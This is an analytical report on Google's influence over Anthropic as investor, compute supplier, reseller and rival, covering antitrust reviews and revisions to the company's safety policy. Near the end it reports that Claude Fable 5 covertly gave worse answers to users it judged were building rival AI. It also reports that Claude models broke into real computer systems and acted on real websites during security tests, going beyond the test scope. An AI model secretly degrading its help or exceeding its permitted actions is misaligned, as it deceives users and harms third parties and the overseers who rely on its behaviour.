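If Google delivered a fifth less compute than planned for three months, it would give up about $0.8 billion in revenue, based on the average minimum. Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, so it might lose about $1.4 billion in sales but save the $0.8 billion it would have paid Google. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Google about another $1.5 billion on its $147 billion stake. On these figures, the cut would hurt Google more than Anthropic.

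The example leaves out some things that favour Google. If chips were scarce, Google could rent Anthropic's share to another customer or use it for Gemini, and so lose little revenue. Any loss on its Anthropic shares would also be only on paper unless it sold them. And if Claude became slow or unreliable, Anthropic might permanently lose customers, some of them to Gemini. Even so, Google would be risking a very large investment, so it would have to want a particular concession badly.

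Other suppliers also rely on Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that companies can finance new data centres because Anthropic has promised to rent them. If Google visibly damaged Anthropic's ability to pay, those companies and their lenders would suffer too, and some of them supply Google.

Small favours and delays are easier for Google to use than open threats because they do not put its investment at risk, but they also give it less influence. An Anthropic manager might give up a minor point in a commercial negotiation to get new chips a month earlier, but would be much less likely to change how the company tests a dangerous model. Google's leverage is therefore probably greatest over matters such as prices, delivery dates and which chips Anthropic uses.

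### Pressure to sell, without any request from Google

Some critics worry more about Anthropic's compute bills than about what Google might ask for. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts the company's long commitments with those of its customers, many of whom can cut back or stop with little or no notice. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

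TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026) argues that such commitments leave a company less able to negotiate and more dependent on its suppliers. Once Anthropic has contracted for capacity, it must fill that capacity with paying customers, sell it cheaply or bear the loss.

Fixed compute bills also raise the cost of delaying a model. If a delay reduced Anthropic's revenue by 10% for one quarter, it would lose about $1.7 billion in sales at the third quarter's level. Anthropic spent 58% of that quarter's revenue on compute. If it could cut its compute bill in line with sales, it would save about $1.0 billion, and the delay would cost it $0.7 billion. If the whole bill were fixed, the delay would cost $1.7 billion, more than twice as much. Anthropic could use the idle chips for research or safety tests, but that work would not bring in revenue to cover the bill that quarter.

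This pressure would exist even if nobody at Google mentioned a release date. It also affects the directors chosen by the Trust, even though Google cannot vote them out. They have to approve budgets too, and a director who favours a delay needs to know how the company will pay for it.

The pressure is weaker today than the size of the commitments suggests. With about $249 billion in cash, Anthropic could absorb a loss of $1.7 billion many times over. Committing early has also helped its finances so far. Compute cost about twice the company's revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of revenue a year later, because sales grew faster than the payments it had already agreed to. The commitments would become dangerous if growth slowed, as Anthropic expects it to over time, while the payments kept rising.

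Anthropic chose these commitments, and its contracts with Amazon and Microsoft also require minimum payments regardless of use. Whoever builds new data centres for a company needs enough certainty of being paid, so Anthropic would still face most of this pressure if it replaced Google with another supplier.

It is harder to show that every AI company faces terms this strict. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracks compute contracts across the industry and marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, but no other buyer's. This is partly because Anthropic had to disclose its terms when it listed, while most of OpenAI's remain private.

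Anthropic could also have paid for more flexibility. SpaceX accepts 90 days' notice, and short-term rentals are even more flexible, but both seem to cost more for the same compute. Anthropic accepted long commitments partly to get cheaper capacity, which made slowing down more expensive. To make a long safety delay easier to afford, it would need a large cash reserve or more expensive contracts that it can leave, whichever company owns the chips.

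## What does Google gain as reseller and rival, and what have competition authorities said?

Google earns money when it sells Claude, and it learns who is buying it. It also sells Gemini to many of the same customers. Anthropic has warned shareholders about this combination but has not accused Google of abusing it. In 2024, the UK's competition authority concluded that Google could not influence Anthropic's commercial decisions. At that time, Google had invested less than a tenth of what it has now.

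### How Google sells Claude

A company that already uses Google's cloud can buy Claude through its existing account. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, as Business Standard's *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (2026) explains. Amazon and Microsoft sell Claude in the same way.

When Anthropic sells through a cloud provider, it sets the price, provides the service and may have its own contract with the customer, but the cloud provider collects the money. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. These figures come from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of a Reuters report on the confidential September draft of the prospectus. Anthropic warned in that draft that a dispute or delay in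 collection could hurt its cash flow even when it had a direct contract with the customer.

Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about $351 million, or 16%, of the $2.16 billion in Claude sales they handled in 2025. At that rate, Google would keep $160 of a $1,000 Claude sale, and Anthropic would record the full $1,000 as revenue and the $160 as a marketing cost. Futurum Group says US accounting rules permit this, but OpenAI has told its investors and staff that the method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

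The fee may have risen since. Anthropic's payments to all its sales partners grew by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic sold about $7.8 billion through the three clouds in the later period, so if the clouds received the whole increase, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar sold. Other partners may have received part of the increase, and the published figures do not separate their share from the clouds' share.

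### How much of Anthropic's revenue passes through the clouds

The share of Anthropic's sales made through cloud providers grew quickly until 2025 and has started to fall. The table combines percentages from several drafts of the prospectus with the first-half revenue of $16.3 billion reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The last row is calculated from the two above it.

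| Period | Share of revenue sold through clouds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% | |
| 2024 | 32% | |
| 2025 | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | 48% | about $7.8 billion |
| First nine months of 2026 | 44% | about $14.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | about 40% | about $6.8 billion |

The 2025 figure covers Amazon and Google, while the 2026 figures also include Microsoft. In the third quarter Anthropic sold about $10.2 billion without going through the cloud providers, more than in the whole first half of the year. Sales through the cloud providers are still growing, but Anthropic's other sales are growing faster.

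None of the published figures show Google's share. If Google handled half of the $14.7 billion at a 16% fee, it earned about $1.2 billion in nine months. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google for compute average about $12.4 billion every nine months, so Google probably gets far more revenue from renting chips to Anthropic than from reselling Claude.

The arrangement also benefits Anthropic. Business customers often take months to approve a new supplier, and many have already committed to spending a set amount with their cloud provider. Anthropic said in the September draft that the cloud providers' sales teams let it reach more customers than it believed any single organisation could easily reach alone. If Google stopped selling Claude, customers could buy it from Anthropic or Amazon, but some would stay with Google and switch to Gemini because that would be easier.

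### What Google can see

Google knows which of its cloud customers buy Claude and how much they spend, because it bills them. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic states in its prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate".

Suppose a bank spends $5 million a year on Claude through Google's cloud, and its spending has doubled in six months. A Gemini salesperson with this information would know which customer to approach and what price to beat, while an ordinary competitor would have to guess. With similar information from thousands of customers, Google would know which industries use Claude most and which discounts work.

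A contract can forbid a reseller from passing such information to its own product teams, and the reseller can restrict which employees see it. The public terms do not show how far Anthropic's agreement with Google requires either safeguard. Google learns prices and sales volumes from billing customers, but billing alone does not give it access to the contents of their conversations or to the model itself.

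### Why Google might favour Gemini

Anthropic warns that cloud providers could promote their own models over Claude. Google has a financial incentive to do so, though its other income from Anthropic weakens that incentive. The table compares two $1,000 sales, assuming a 16% fee and compute costs equal to 58% of revenue (Anthropic's average in the third quarter). It also assumes that Anthropic buys all of this compute from Google and that Google's cost of providing it is 60% of the price.

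| | Customer buys Claude through Google | Customer buys Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Google's fee or sales revenue | $160 | $1,000 |
| Google's revenue from Anthropic's compute | $580 | |
| Google's cost of providing the compute | $348 | $348 |
| Left for Google | $392 | $652 |

On these assumptions, Google makes $260 more if the customer chooses Gemini, but it still makes a good profit from Claude. As a shareholder, it also has an interest in whatever Anthropic earns from the sale. If Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's chips instead, Google would keep only the $160 fee and would have a much stronger reason to favour Gemini.

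A competitor that profits from its rival's sales also has less reason to compete hard. If Google won a customer from Claude by cutting Gemini's price, it would lose some of the fees and compute profits it earns from Claude, and its stake in Anthropic would lose some value. Customers could therefore pay more, even if Google never tried to influence Anthropic and both companies set their prices independently.

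### A disclosed risk is not evidence of abuse

A company selling shares must disclose the main risks to its business and can be sued for omitting one, so it has good reason to list problems that may never occur. Anthropic's statement that its partners' overlapping roles create conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate" shows that it takes the risk seriously, but does not show that Google has misused information or held back Claude to help Gemini.

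The warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic knew of no such case. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim against Alphabet for describing a data-security problem as only a possibility when it had allegedly already happened. Anthropic would risk a similar claim if it knew that Google had used Anthropic's sales data against it but said only that this "could" happen. However, Anthropic might never find out, because lost customers rarely explain how a competitor arrived at its offer.

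### The UK decision of November 2024

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has conducted the most detailed official examination of Google's influence over Anthropic. It asked for comments on the partnership in July 2024, opened a formal inquiry on October 24 and announced its decision on November 19, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

The CMA may review a deal only if two businesses have come under common ownership or control and the deal is large enough in the UK. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains that the lowest level of control is "material influence", the ability to significantly affect how a company behaves in its market, including its strategic direction. An investor can have this influence without votes, for instance because the company depends on the investor for supplies or loans.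 The CMA may also consider whether the company would avoid certain strategies because it expected them to cause conflict with the investor.

Google had no votes and no board seat, and Anthropic told the CMA that, as far as it knew, no trustee of the Trust had ever worked for Google. But a side letter, a separate agreement between the two companies, gave Google the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The first version of the letter dates from October 2022, several months before the press reported Google's first investment. The CMA blacked out two other rights in the letter at the companies' request.

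The CMA accepted that a right to advise managers could help an investor influence a company. It thought this unlikely here, because other investors had the same or similar rights and did not necessarily want what Google wanted. It also found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests. The argument about other investors is weaker when their interests coincide with Google's. Google and Amazon would both profit if Anthropic bought more compute, for example, so advice from one would not counteract advice from the other.

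The CMA then considered whether Anthropic depended on Google as a supplier. Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider in 2023, and Anthropic sold Claude through several channels and kept raising money from different investors. None of the agreements required Google's consent to a course of action. The CMA also read a large number of internal documents from both companies, which showed frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters such as carrying out the compute and distribution agreements.

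The CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, so it had no power to review the partnership and did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition. Its finding on influence is fairly strong evidence for that period because the CMA used documents that outsiders cannot see. But the CMA was examining Anthropic's commercial policy, and did not investigate whether Google's money affected safety tests or release dates.

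The CMA had dismissed a case about Amazon's partnership with Anthropic two months earlier for a different reason. Anthropic's UK sales were too small and the two companies' combined market share was below 25%, according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*. The Google decision is therefore better evidence about influence than the Amazon one.

### What has changed since the UK decision

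The CMA made its finding 17 months before Google's April 2026 commitment. Some of the facts it relied on have changed a great deal.

| What the CMA considered | In 2024 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's votes and board seats | None | None |
| Google's investment | Under $3 billion | About $33 billion |
| Main compute supplier | Amazon | Minimum commitment to Google exceeds the one to Amazon |
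| Sales through cloud companies | 32% of revenue | 44% over nine months |
| Anthropic's own money | Dependent on repeated funding rounds | About $249 billion, including the listing |
| Anthropic's UK sales | At most £70 million | Probably well above £100 million |

In April 2026, Anthropic still described Amazon as its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", according to Business Standard. Anthropic's greater reliance on Google's chips strengthens the case that Google has material influence over it, while Anthropic's cash and newer suppliers, Microsoft and SpaceX, weaken that case. A new review would probably depend on whether Anthropic could replace Google's compute in time to resist pressure, which is less obvious than it was in 2024.

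The size test would be a smaller obstacle. Parliament raised the threshold for UK turnover from £70 million to £100 million in January 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so it would exceed the threshold if about 0.4% of that came from British customers. The result for a deal in 2026 is less certain because the CMA normally uses the last full financial year. Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2025 and would have needed roughly 3% of it to come from the UK.

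### The US study of cloud and AI partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a study of these partnerships in January 2024 under its chair, Lina Khan. It sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it make companies answer questions without accusing them of breaking the law. According to ITPro's *FTC announces probe into big name AI investments*, the agency asked why the companies had invested and how the investments affected product releases and board-level discussions.

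The FTC published the staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) on January 17, 2025. In its announcement, the FTC wrote that the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in three partnerships, including Google's with Anthropic. The report found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" over the AI developers "to varying degrees", as quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). This finding also covers Microsoft and OpenAI, so it does not show that Google had all three kinds of rights over Anthropic.

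FTC staff worried that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing resources and engineers, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025). They also thought that AI developers might find it harder to change suppliers, and that the cloud companies might obtain sensitive technical and business information.

The study did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally, so it neither clears Google nor finds against it. The staff also wrote that their views were not necessarily those of the commissioners.

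Andrew N. Ferguson replaced Khan as FTC chair within days, on January 20. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported part of the report and dissented from part of it. In August, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman, still described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

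### The search monopoly case

A US antitrust case about internet search came closer to ending Google's investment in Anthropic. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. As remedies, the Justice Department asked the court in November to make Google sell its Chrome browser and give up its stakes in AI companies whose products might compete with search.

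The department feared that AI chatbots could become the first serious rivals to Google's search engine in years, and that Google might weaken them by owning part of the companies that make them. It did not claim that buying the Anthropic stake had been illegal. A forced sale would have removed Google's conflict of interest as a shareholder, but Google would have remained Anthropic's supplier, reseller and competitor.

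Anthropic opposed the sale, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would hurt the company and help OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Anthropic was protecting its own finances, since it still needed to raise large sums and a rushed sale of 14% of its stock could have lowered the price other investors would pay. Its argument also had some merit on competition grounds, because a remedy meant to protect Google's rivals could have weakened one of them.

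The Justice Department dropped the demand in March 2025. It said that banning Google from AI investments "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", and asked instead that Google give notice of future investments. In his remedies decision that September, Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome, but barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The final judgment did not affect Google's stake in Anthropic. Both sides appealed early in 2026.

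Google kept its stake because the government stopped asking the court to make Google sell it. Judge Mehta did not have to decide whether the stake gave Google influence over Anthropic, so his judgment is not evidence on that question. The case predates the April 2026 commitment, which is more than ten times as large as the investment the Justice Department wanted Google to sell.

### Whether non-voting shares avoid merger review

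In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires investors to notify the government before large purchases of voting stock and wait for it to respond. Google could therefore generally buy $10 billion of non-voting Class N shares without filing, though antitrust law would still apply to the purchase. Someone who bought a large block from Google and received voting shares might have to file.

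Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the rule against harmful acquisitions, is broader. It covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock, voting or not, if the purchase may substantially reduce competition. It exempts shares held only as an investment, provided the owner does not use them "by voting or otherwise" to reduce competition. The government can sue years after the purchase, but without the early warning of a filing, it has to discover the deal on its own and prove its case.

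That risk can last for decades, as the chemical company du Pont found. It bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and also sold the carmaker paint and fabrics. The government sued in 1949, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the stake violated Section 7 because it had helped du Pont win General Motors' business. A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares if it gave up most of their voting rights. The Supreme Court rejected that solution in 1961 and ordered du Pont to sell the shares.

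The du Pont case shows that a supplier's stake in its customer can still raise competition concerns after the supplier gives up its votes. But du Pont had voting shares and close ties to General Motors' board, both of which helped the government's case, and Google has neither at Anthropic. The government would have to show that Google's money or contracts had kept business from other chip and cloud companies, which would be difficult while Anthropic was signing contracts of similar size with Google's competitors.

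The UK's test of material influence can cover non-voting shares, as the CMA's inquiry showed. The CMA generally has four months to act after a deal closes, or after its main facts become public if that is later. For the shares Google bought in November 2026, the deadline would be around March 20, 2027, although the CMA would first have to conclude that Google had gained material influence.

European Union merger law is harder to apply because it requires "decisive influence", roughly the power to determine a company's main commercial decisions. A 13.4% stake without voting rights would almost certainly fall short. Germany can examine smaller stakes that give an investor "competitively significant influence" over a competitor, so its competition authority might be able to review Google's stake even if the European Commission could not.

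### No known review of the 2026 investment

As of early December 2026, no competition authority in the US, UK or EU appears to have announced a review of Google's April commitment or its November purchase. Anthropic said in its October draft prospectus that its ties to the cloud companies had attracted antitrust scrutiny in the earlier inquiries and could attract more.

The FTC is investigating Anthropic over AI safety and consumer protection, not Google's shares. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported on October 26 that the agency had demanded testimony from the company's executives. The investigation could still produce evidence about how Anthropic makes safety decisions, including any part investors play in them.

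### Lina Khan's criticism

Khan returned to the subject the week Anthropic listed, telling Axios that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reports. Others have taken the criticism beyond competition. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026), three experts discuss how a downturn in AI could hurt workers and retirement savers who own no AI stocks themselves.

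The companies made their main public defence in November 2024, when the CMA announced its decision, two years before Khan's remarks. Google told TechRepublic that Anthropic "is free to use multiple cloud providers and does", and that Google did not demand exclusive rights to Anthropic's technology. Anthropic called its independence a "core attribute" that served its mission and its customers. Anthropic's later contracts with Microsoft and SpaceX support this defence.

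Anthropic is free to use other clouds, so Google has not locked it in. But Khan is right that Google has a conflict of interest, because wherever Anthropic buys its chips, Google sees what its own cloud customers pay for Claude while trying to sell them Gemini. Anthropic describes the conflict in much the same way in its prospectus. Neither Khan nor the FTC's staff has published evidence that Google used its position to change a decision at Anthropic.

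Authorities could reduce the conflict without making Google sell its shares. The European Commission faced a similar problem with Amazon, which ran an online marketplace for independent sellers while competing with them as a retailer. In 2022 Amazon promised not to use the sellers' private data in its own retail business, and the Commission closed the case without finding that Amazon had broken the law. Under a similar promise, Google would have to keep data on Claude's customers away from the people who price and sell Gemini, and an outside monitor would need access to Google's records to check that it did.

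## Have Anthropic's safety decisions changed as Google's money has grown?

Anthropic has changed its approach to safety, but no public evidence shows that Google's money was the cause. Anthropic made its largest retreat in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause dangerous development. Google committed up to $40 billion two months later. Some of Anthropic's later decisions were more cautious and others less so, and competition, government action or the stock market listing explains them better than pressure from Google.

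### What would count as evidence

If Google's money affected safety at Anthropic, there should be a decision that came after the money, favoured Google or speed, and is not better explained by competition, government pressure or the listing. Releasing a model early because Google wanted more sales would meet this test, but releasing it early because OpenAI was about to launch a better one would not.

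The test is hard to apply because Google profits from Anthropic's sales but also competes with it. If Anthropic moved faster, that alone would not show that Google got what it wanted.

The timing of Google's payments doesn't settle the question either, because investors negotiate before they pay. Google made most of its payments from April 2026 onward, but the companies signed their hosting contract and a share-purchase agreement in March, so they were probably already negotiating in February.

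Google has had a contractual right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but outsiders cannot see those talks. The UK's competition authority redacted two other rights in the letter that sets out this one. Outsiders also cannot see whether managers have avoided a decision because they expected Google to dislike it. The UK authority read internal documents in 2024 and found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google, but nobody has published a similar check for 2026.

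### Who decides on safety at Anthropic

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own policy on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, leaves the main decisions to chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that assesses how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Amodei and the officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to develop or release. They then send the report and their decision to the board and the Trust, which normally learn of the decision only at that point.

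The board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. The Trust can therefore block a report that depends heavily on this argument. However, managers write the report, so they have much influence over how heavily it does.

The Trust also receives regular briefings, can demand an outside review of the reports, and must approve the reviewers. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, which rules out Google. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy itself, the board approves them, and the Trust is only consulted.

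Google has no role in any of these steps. The officer must check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. This duty should cover Google's agreements, but Anthropic does not publish the results. At least 200 employees also see each risk report in full, and staff can report breaches anonymously. Many colleagues could therefore notice if a manager weakened a safety test to please Google, but a manager who scheduled a release sooner might never have to explain why.

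### The commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. If its models became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, it would have to pause training more powerful ones. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training." Anthropic also reserved the right in the policy to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

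The table lists later changes to the policy, based on Anthropic's change records. Google made its $40 billion commitment on April 24, 2026, between versions 3.1 and 3.2 of the policy.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safeguards must keep pace with capabilities | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps that commitment, replaces some fixed tests with judgment, allows six months between full assessments instead of three | Mostly looser |
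| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds capability thresholds, drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring the current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause, adds risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on pausing, more open |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies a threshold and states that Anthropic remains free to pause | Little change |
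| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Trust demand outside reviews and approve reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrows the threshold for AI research, limits who sees full reports, requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed |

SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, noticed the loosening early. It cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after version 2.0 of the policy and to 1.7 a year later, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The essay also cites a prediction market where the estimated chance that Anthropic would ever pause fell from about a third to about 2% as the company revised the policy.

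### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

When it published version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. The results of longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The company added that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness than safety.

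Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost.

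*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, treats the old promise as a real commitment to pause. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning and found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard, but warned that firms that had copied the old policy might now copy the retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned many promises, including the one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

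*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* offers a financial explanation, arguing that investors who had just paid $30 billion for Anthropic shares expected growth that a pause would destroy. The company was worth about $4 billion when it wrote the first policy and $380 billion when it dropped the commitment to pause, and each revision came at a higher valuation.

Rising valuations are weak evidence that investment changed Anthropic's safety decisions, because the company's value rose so steadily that almost anything it did later, good or bad, happened at a higher valuation. The argument about incentives is stronger, but it applies to every investor, including Singapore's GIC, which led the February round before Google made its large purchases.

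Dropping the commitment favoured speed, so it meets the first part of the test. The decision came before most of Google's money, though possibly during negotiations, and competition explains it well. There is no evidence that Google asked for it. Google did contribute as a competitor, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason and that competition includes Google's Gemini models.

### When Anthropic would still delay

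Version 3.4 keeps two commitments to delay, and both depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

Under the first commitment, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures before going ahead. In other situations, it promises only to seriously consider a pause.

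Google can therefore affect Anthropic's duty to delay without using its shares or contracts. The first commitment would not apply if Google were about to finish a comparable model, and the second would not apply if Google alone had weak safeguards.

The definition of a highly capable model matters for the same reason. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that a year brings as much progress as two years did before. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, which makes nine times as much effective computing in total. At double the rate, a year would bring:

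9 × 9 = 81 times as much

In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed this threshold. Under version 3.4, AI tools that greatly speed up research would not meet it if other sources of progress had slowed enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic said it made the change because it wanted to detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

The July change came after Google's money and made a delay less likely, so it deserves suspicion under the test. But it did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and on November 10 that it had met it. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment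 uncertain.

By contrast, Version 3.2 gave the Trust, over which Google has no power, more control of outside reviews five days after Google's commitment. Anthropic probably drafted the change before the commitment and not in response to it, but an investor seeking weaker oversight would be unlikely to want it.

### The Pentagon dispute

In late February 2026, talks between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over military use of Claude broke down. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

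*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and sued, telling the court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk. The contract was small for a company that earned that much about every two days in the first half of 2026. The larger danger was that defence contractors and other customers would leave.

In late March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation and the accompanying orders, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But an appeals court upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one on September 25, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

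Some investors tried to influence how Anthropic handled the dispute. Reuters reported in early March that several wanted the company to ease the conflict, and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each said publicly that they would keep offering Claude for work outside defence. Microsoft also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of Google and OpenAI employees in a personal capacity.

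None of these accounts describes Google asking Anthropic to give way. Google may have raised the dispute privately, as other investors did. Google also stood to gain from Anthropic's refusal, because it sells AI to the Pentagon. In April, the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified work for any lawful purpose, terms similar to those Anthropic had rejected.

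The original refusal came before Google's April commitment, so it isn't evidence of how Anthropic behaves with that money. Anthropic's conduct in October is stronger evidence, because it was still fighting the government in court after Google had invested another $20 billion. Anthropic had not dropped its limits, even if an investor's request for calm was meant to make it do so.

Anthropic's decision to refuse the Pentagon is good evidence that the company will accept a large commercial risk for a principle, but weaker evidence about decisions that the public cannot see. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers reward visible safety. Anthropic refused the Pentagon publicly, and its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion within months, though rapid sales growth and other factors contributed. Customers could not see a decision to train a model with weaker safeguards, and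 nobody seemed to mind SaferAI's lower scores. A quiet concession to Google would harm Anthropic's reputation much less than a public one to the Pentagon.

### An investor's report to the White House

The closest thing to a documented case of an investor affecting Anthropic's model releases involves Amazon. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide.

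According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the government acted after Jassy brought the White House a report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. At least six companies raised the matter with senior officials within a day, but the essay names only Amazon. The government's evidence is classified. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

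Amazon's motive is unclear. It had financial reasons not to report the flaw, because it loses reselling fees when Claude is unavailable and the suspension could have reduced the value of its stake. It may have thought the flaw was dangerous. The government made the decision, and Amazon did not need shares or contract rights to report a security problem. Google could also report one, but no public evidence connects Google to the June suspension.

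Three days before that suspension, Anthropic had released Fable 5 with a restriction aimed at competitors. When the model classified someone's work as developing a rival's advanced AI, it gave worse answers without telling the user. Researchers found the restriction in the fine print within hours. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and kept the restriction but made it visible.

Anthropic introduced the restriction, which could hinder Google and other rivals, less than two months after taking $10 billion from Google. Anthropic was wrong to hide the restriction, but it is one of the clearer signs that the company still competes with its investor.

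### Internet access in safety tests

In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all in tests from the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet.

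Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of Claude's work and disclosed them on July 30. It later discovered that the search had missed some records, found a fourth case from January, and extended the search to about 481 million records. The extended search found no others as serious.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

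On October 9, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

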